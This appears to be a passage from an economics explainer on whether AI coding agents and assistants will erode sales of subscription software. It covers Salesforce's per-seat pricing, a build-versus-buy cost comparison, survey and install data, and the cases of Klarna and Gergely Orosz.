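This shows that Salesforce had not yet lost many customers, but revenue reacts slowly when customers sign long contracts. If every customer signs for three years, only a third can leave in any one year, and if 15% of those leave, revenue falls by 5%. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts that the company had lengthened its contracts across all types of customer. Any departures will therefore take longer to show in its revenue.

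Share prices react faster because they depend on profits many years ahead. In the simplest model, a company's profit E grows at a rate g forever and investors want a return of r, so the company is worth

E/(r − g)

For investors who want a 10% annual return, a company is worth 20 times its annual profit if that profit grows by 5% a year, and about 11 times if it grows by 1%. Lange put Salesforce's price at about 11 times its expected earnings, so by this calculation investors expected its profit to grow very slowly rather than collapse. They may have expected somewhat more growth, because the calculation assumes that the company pays out all its profit, and analysts usually leave the cost of paying employees in shares out of expected earnings.

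### Building, asking an assistant and cutting seats

Investors worried that AI could reduce software sales in several ways. A wholesaler that pays for 50 seats on a sales system, for example, could have a coding agent write a replacement. Its staff could instead ask a general AI assistant to do the work, without opening a separate application. Or the wholesaler could keep the system but need only 40 seats, because AI lets fewer salespeople do the same work.

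These threats affect different vendors. Anthropic's plug-in did legal tasks inside an assistant, so it mainly threatened companies that sell tools for those tasks. Falling seat counts threaten vendors that charge per user, however hard their products are to copy. Intuit sells many of its tax and accounting programs to households and very small firms, so losing seats is unlikely to be its investors' main concern.

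Salesforce is responding to the risk of losing seats by charging more for each one. Premium versions with more AI features cost 60% to 80% more than ordinary ones, according to Lange. If a customer gave up 37.5% of its seats and moved the rest to a version costing 60% more, it would still pay the same total. So far, premium versions make up only about 6% of Salesforce's licences for sales and customer service. They raise the average price by about 4%, enough to offset the loss of about 4% of seats.

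Benioff described the seats as "durable". Salesforce published its number of user accounts in 2006 but no longer does, so outsiders can't check his claim. Ehsan suggests watching whether vendors start charging for use instead of per seat, since they could then bill for work that AI agents do in their systems. Charging for use would protect a vendor whose customers employ fewer people, but not one whose customers have built their own software.

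### What it costs to build instead of buy

Malo and colleagues compare the costs of buying and building for one customer and one job. The customer doesn't have to copy a whole product, only the functions it uses. Over T months, buying costs

price × T + integration + administration + lock-in

Integration means connecting the product to other systems, and lock-in is the cost of depending on the vendor. Building costs

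writing + checking + migration + (hosting + maintenance) × T + expected failures

Migration means moving the customer's data and habits to the new tool. Expected failures are the chance that the tool fails times the damage a failure would do. Building is a credible option when its total is lower, after allowing for things hard to price, such as trust and control. Malo and colleagues have not measured these costs. They offer the formulas as a list of what a proper test would have to record.

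In a hypothetical case, a company pays $20 a month for each of 50 software seats, or $36,000 over 36 months. For simplicity, it has no integration, administration or lock-in costs. The table compares this with the cost of building the software, first with a current AI agent and then with two possible improvements.

| Cost over 36 months | Agent as it is now | Writing becomes free | Maintenance cost halves |
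|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Checking | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Migration | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Hosting, at $100 a month | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Maintenance, at $700 a month | $25,200 | $25,200 | $12,600 |
| Expected failures | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total for building | $44,800 | $39,800 | $32,200 |
| Buying | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |

Writing the program makes up only 11% of the cost, so buying would still be cheaper for the company even if an agent wrote it for free. If agents instead halved the cost of maintenance, building would be $3,800 cheaper than buying. Most measurements of coding agents, such as the length of task they can finish, are therefore of little use in deciding whether customers should build.

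The result also depends on the number of seats, because a subscription costs more with every user while most of the costs of building stay the same. Even with the current agent, building would be cheaper for a company with 63 seats or more. Large companies have the most to gain from building, but they can also negotiate discounts, and they tend to use more of a product's functions and connect it to more of their other systems.

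A vendor can cut its price before it loses the sale. If maintenance cost half what it does now, the vendor in the example could keep the customer by lowering its price from $20 to about $17.80. The vendor's revenue from that customer would fall by 11%, but no count of replaced software would include the customer, because it would have built nothing. Oliver Hart, a Harvard economist who studies why firms buy or make what they need, told Kahn that some companies may experiment with building partly to get better terms from vendors.

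### What buyers have done so far

If customers had moved much of their spending from buying software to building it, the change should appear in national accounts. Malo and colleagues use figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which divides business investment in software into three kinds. The table gives each kind's share, and the middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two.

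| Kind of software | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom, from outside firms | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Written in-house | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Packaged software gained share from both kinds of custom software. But the bureau values in-house software by what companies pay their developers. If a bank pays its programmers $1 million and gets ten programs one year and twenty the next, the bureau records $1 million in both years. If an accountant has an agent write a tool, it may add nothing to the figures. The figures also end in 2025, before the newest agents were released. They make a large shift in spending before 2026 unlikely, but they can't rule out a large rise in the amount of software companies write for themselves.

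The fall in the middle row may be an early sign of trouble for contractors, whose work coding agents can replace most directly. Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, had 21.9% fewer active buyers in its latest reported quarter than a year earlier, and its management partly blamed AI. Fiverr also sells many services besides programming, so the decline is only weak evidence about programming contractors. Employment at American software publishers, however, was less than 2% below its peak in August 2026.

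The consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations in May and June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Of the respondents, 32% said their organisation had turned down at least one program or feature that it could build itself with coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). According to ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*, such decisions were most common in technology companies, followed by healthcare, professional services, and energy and materials.

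The 32% is a large share of organisations, but it could be a very small share of spending. A company with 500 software products that decides against one extra feature counts the same as a company that cancels its sales system. The question covered what organisations could build, so the answers don't show whether they built it or still use it. Only about 20% of respondents said their organisations were using coding agents on a large scale. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least a third of the organisations that turned down a purchase did so before using agents widely.

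Programmers reported less replacement. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, only 18.6% of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house said they were replacing a paid vendor. The most common answers were small scripts, at 77.3%, and internal tools for their own team, at 63.0%. Programmers don't always know what their employer has cancelled, so 18.6% may be too low. Still, much of the software built in-house seems to be tools that no vendor would have sold, which fits Sinofsky's prediction of more software better than Selland's warning to vendors.

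Companies also have to pay for the AI. A July survey of at least 500 senior American executives by the consultancy EY (2026) found that many organisations were developing custom software in-house, but that most of the executives were reconsidering their approach to AI because of the cost of using the models.

### Bruno and Postman

Programmers can also replace a paid product with someone else's free one. Postman is a commercial tool for testing the connections through which programs exchange data, and Bruno is an open-source alternative. Malo and colleagues counted how often people installed each with Homebrew, which many programmers use to install software on Apple computers.

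| Program | Early installs per year | Installs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Postman | 63,350 (2019) | 139,258 |
| Bruno | Almost none | 75,820 |

Bruno reached 54% of Postman's installs, but Postman's installs more than doubled. Some programmers probably have both, and an install isn't a paid seat, so these figures don't show that Postman lost money. They are even weaker evidence about AI, because Bruno's developers started it before ChatGPT, and in 2023 Postman withdrew a mode that let people work offline without an account, which gave many of them a reason to look for an alternative. If Bruno does overtake Postman, one product will have replaced another, as Git replaced BitKeeper.

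Bruno was also the only clear success among the free alternatives in this comparison. AppFlowy, an alternative to the note-taking program Notion, had 2.4% as many installs as Notion.

### What Klarna replaced

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known customer to have dropped a large vendor. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told investors in August 2024 that Klarna had shut down Salesforce and would soon do the same with Workday, its personnel system. Many people concluded that an AI model had replaced both.

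Siemiatkowski corrected this on X in March 2025, writing that Klarna had not replaced its subscription software with a language model. Its staff had gathered scattered company data into an internal system, built partly on a database from an outside vendor, Neo4j, and then used AI to build on that data. He doubted that most companies would follow, and thought it more likely that a smaller number of software vendors would do similar work and sell it to everyone else.

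By his account, custom software had replaced a packaged product, although Klarna still bought some of the parts. Outsiders can't tell whether the new system was cheaper than Salesforce without figures for what it costs to write and maintain. Klarna has more programmers than most companies of its size. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to present itself as a leader in AI.

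Klarna is a clearer example of the threat to per-seat pricing. According to its share prospectus, its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to 3,400 at the end of 2024. A vendor that charged for every employee would have lost nearly 40% of its revenue from Klarna over those two years, even if Klarna had kept the product.

Lucid, which sells diagram software, has described a smaller project in more detail. Its product team looked at commercial tools for researching customer accounts, then built its own, called Archie. According to Malo and colleagues, the team had to pay for AI use, review the code and do security work, and it was unsure about maintenance. These costs dominate the invented case above.

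### When an assistant does the task

An AI assistant can make a product unnecessary without anyone writing a replacement. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to twelve commercial products and found no new ones for QuillBot, which rephrases text, after coding agents arrived in February 2025. One likely reason is that any chatbot can rephrase a paragraph, so there is little point in writing a separate program. They did not measure whether QuillBot had lost customers.

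AI companies have also added functions that people used to get from office and design programs. ChatGPT's agent mode has been able to make slides and spreadsheets since July 2025. That September, Anthropic let Claude create and edit Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. ChatGPT can also produce finished pictures, and Claude can lay out web pages and draw diagrams.

Many of these functions still depend on the older programs. A manager who asks for a presentation receives a PowerPoint file, and a colleague who wants to move a box will probably open it in PowerPoint. The assistant makes the slides but doesn't replace the program for editing them. Someone who only wanted a poster or a one-page PDF may never need another program. Such occasional users got poor value from a design subscription, so they are probably the first customers Adobe would lose. Companies that sell only a slide maker are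 more at risk because, like companies that competed with bundled software in the 1990s, they can charge only for what their product adds to an assistant the customer already has.

Software that holds a company's records is harder for an assistant to take over. In December 2026 Salesforce released a plug-in called ChatGPTforce, which lets a salesperson ask ChatGPT to plan a meeting or update a sale. The records and the rules on who may see them stay in Salesforce. Salesforce has similar arrangements with Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. All three fit the prediction by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that AI agents will use existing software instead of replacing it.

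Salesforce controls the AI companies' access to its customers' records, so it is in a stronger position than Stac, whose compression program depended on access to Microsoft's operating system. But in the long run, the plug-in could make Salesforce easier to replace. A salesperson who works only through ChatGPT doesn't have to learn Salesforce's screens, and would hardly notice if the employer moved the records to a cheaper system. The employer would still have to move the data and rebuild the rules, but it would no longer have to retrain staff.

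### Upkeep, liability and specialisation

The best argument for continuing to buy software is that writing the code is only a small part of the work. INSEAD Knowledge puts it at 10% of a software engineer's job, and maintaining the program, scaling it and fixing unusual cases at 90%. It gives no source for this split, but by Brooks's formula, a tool that eliminated the 10% would make the whole job only 1.1 times as fast. The argument therefore depends on whether AI can also do much of the 90%. INSEAD Knowledge doubts it can, because language models are partly random and so can't offer the reliability that companies need. That is a good reason not to have a model calculate payroll, but a weaker reason not to have it write a payroll program, since the finished program will give the same answer every time.

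The right to sue a vendor over a data leak, which INSEAD Knowledge also stresses, is often worth little. Software contracts usually cap the vendor's liability, commonly at about a year's fees, so the customer with 50 seats could recover perhaps $12,000, while a serious leak might cost it far more. A vendor's security staff and certificates are probably worth more, because they make a leak less likely.

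Another argument for buying software is that companies do better when they concentrate on their own business. In the 1930s, Ronald Coase began the economic study of when firms make things themselves and when they buy them. As Kahn explains it, firms tend to buy what they can easily describe in a contract and make what is unusual or changes often. Accounting and payroll are much the same everywhere, so most companies should keep buying software for them. A company with an unusual way of setting prices has a better reason to build its own pricing software.

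The economist Lorenz Ekerdt told Kahn that firms have become more specialised over most of the past century and have handed more side tasks to others. He expects AI to increase the amount of niche software, but he thinks the same firms will make it because they already have procedures for security, reviews and maintenance. Hart adds that AI makes it cheaper for vendors to adapt a product to each customer, which removes one reason for customers to build their own. But he thinks vendors may drive some customers to build by making it expensive to take their data elsewhere.

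Kahn compares AI-written software with desktop publishing, which let companies design and print their own documents from the 1980s. The number of American print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995, and employment in printing peaked at about 680,000 in 1998, although many people had expected desktop publishing to put commercial printers out of business. Desktop publishing eliminated specialised jobs such as typesetting and made it easier to open a print shop. The extra competition reduced profits until many of the shops merged or closed. If software follows the same course, the number of vendors could grow even as they become worse investments.

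### Where software comes from

Evans argues in *AI, tools and transformation* that writing code was never the main obstacle. Someone first has to notice that a task needs a tool and work out what the tool should do. A good divorce lawyer thinks about clients all day, not about what a better document system would do. Several companies may fail before one finds the right approach, and hundreds of people in different departments may then have to change how they work.

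This explains why cheap code doesn't automatically produce good new products. It is a weaker defence of existing ones, because the vendor has already done the hard part of working out what the product should do. A company that has used a product for four years knows which functions it needs and can show an agent what the result should look like. It would still have to persuade its departments to change, but so would a company switching to a new vendor.

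Evans also describes how tasks move between improvised tools and formal ones. A small firm that hires ten graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet. PwC, which hires thousands, needs dedicated software with security, records of who did what, and someone responsible for it. A team inside PwC may still use a spreadsheet for a single vacancy because the official system is too rigid. Evans expects chatbots to become another tool for improvised work, alongside Excel and email. The small firm might stay with its spreadsheet for longer, or discover a new product designed for firms like it. On this view, AI can lead a company to start buying software earlier or later than it otherwise would, but the decision still depends on whether a task has become important and regular enough for everyone to do it the same way.

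### Small subscriptions

Many people on both sides expect narrow tools to lose customers first. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, doubted that AI would replace subscription software until he used it to replace a subscription of his own. He had been paying $120 a year for Shoutout, a service that displayed readers' praise on his website. His article *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes how he asked Codex to plan a replacement, corrected the plan, and had a working version after 20 minutes.

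Over 36 months Orosz saves $360. If his time is worth $100 an hour, the work cost about $33, and he can spend about 65 minutes a year on upkeep before he loses money. That should be enough, because the display hardly ever changes. By his estimate, Shoutout has at least ten times as many features as he needed, and he copied only the part he used.

He left Shoutout because of poor service, not price. Its billing page had been broken since 2023, and when he asked for an invoice, support sent him a link that didn't work. They sent a working link two hours later, but he had already moved. The service had changed owners twice while he was a customer, and he had noticed no improvements. In the past, an owner could neglect a small product like this for years because customers wouldn't bother to replace it.

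Orosz is a programmer and enjoyed the work. When the agent got the layout wrong, he chose the software framework himself. Someone without his skills would have taken longer and might not have wanted to run the resulting software. Orosz still expects to pay for products that provide a continuing service, such as personnel systems that keep up with changes in employment law.

Malo and colleagues found a similar pattern among open-source alternatives. All six they identified for Screen Studio, a screen recorder, appeared after February 2025, as did four of the five for Smallpdf, which merges and converts files. These numbers are tiny, and some of the alternatives may not match the paid products well. Larger products lead to bigger projects, such as the Craft suite, which take much longer to become reliable.

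Such cancellations would hardly show in national figures. If 100,000 customers like Orosz cancelled, a market worth hundreds of billions would lose $12 million a year. But the loss could put a company that sells one small tool out of business. Kahn thinks the market may therefore split, with the strongest large vendors continuing to do well while makers of niche applications compete with their own customers. In 2026, however, the share prices of some of the largest vendors fell the most. Investors may have worried less about customers building their own software than about vendors selling fewer seats and competing with AI assistants, or they may have misjudged which products are easy to replace.
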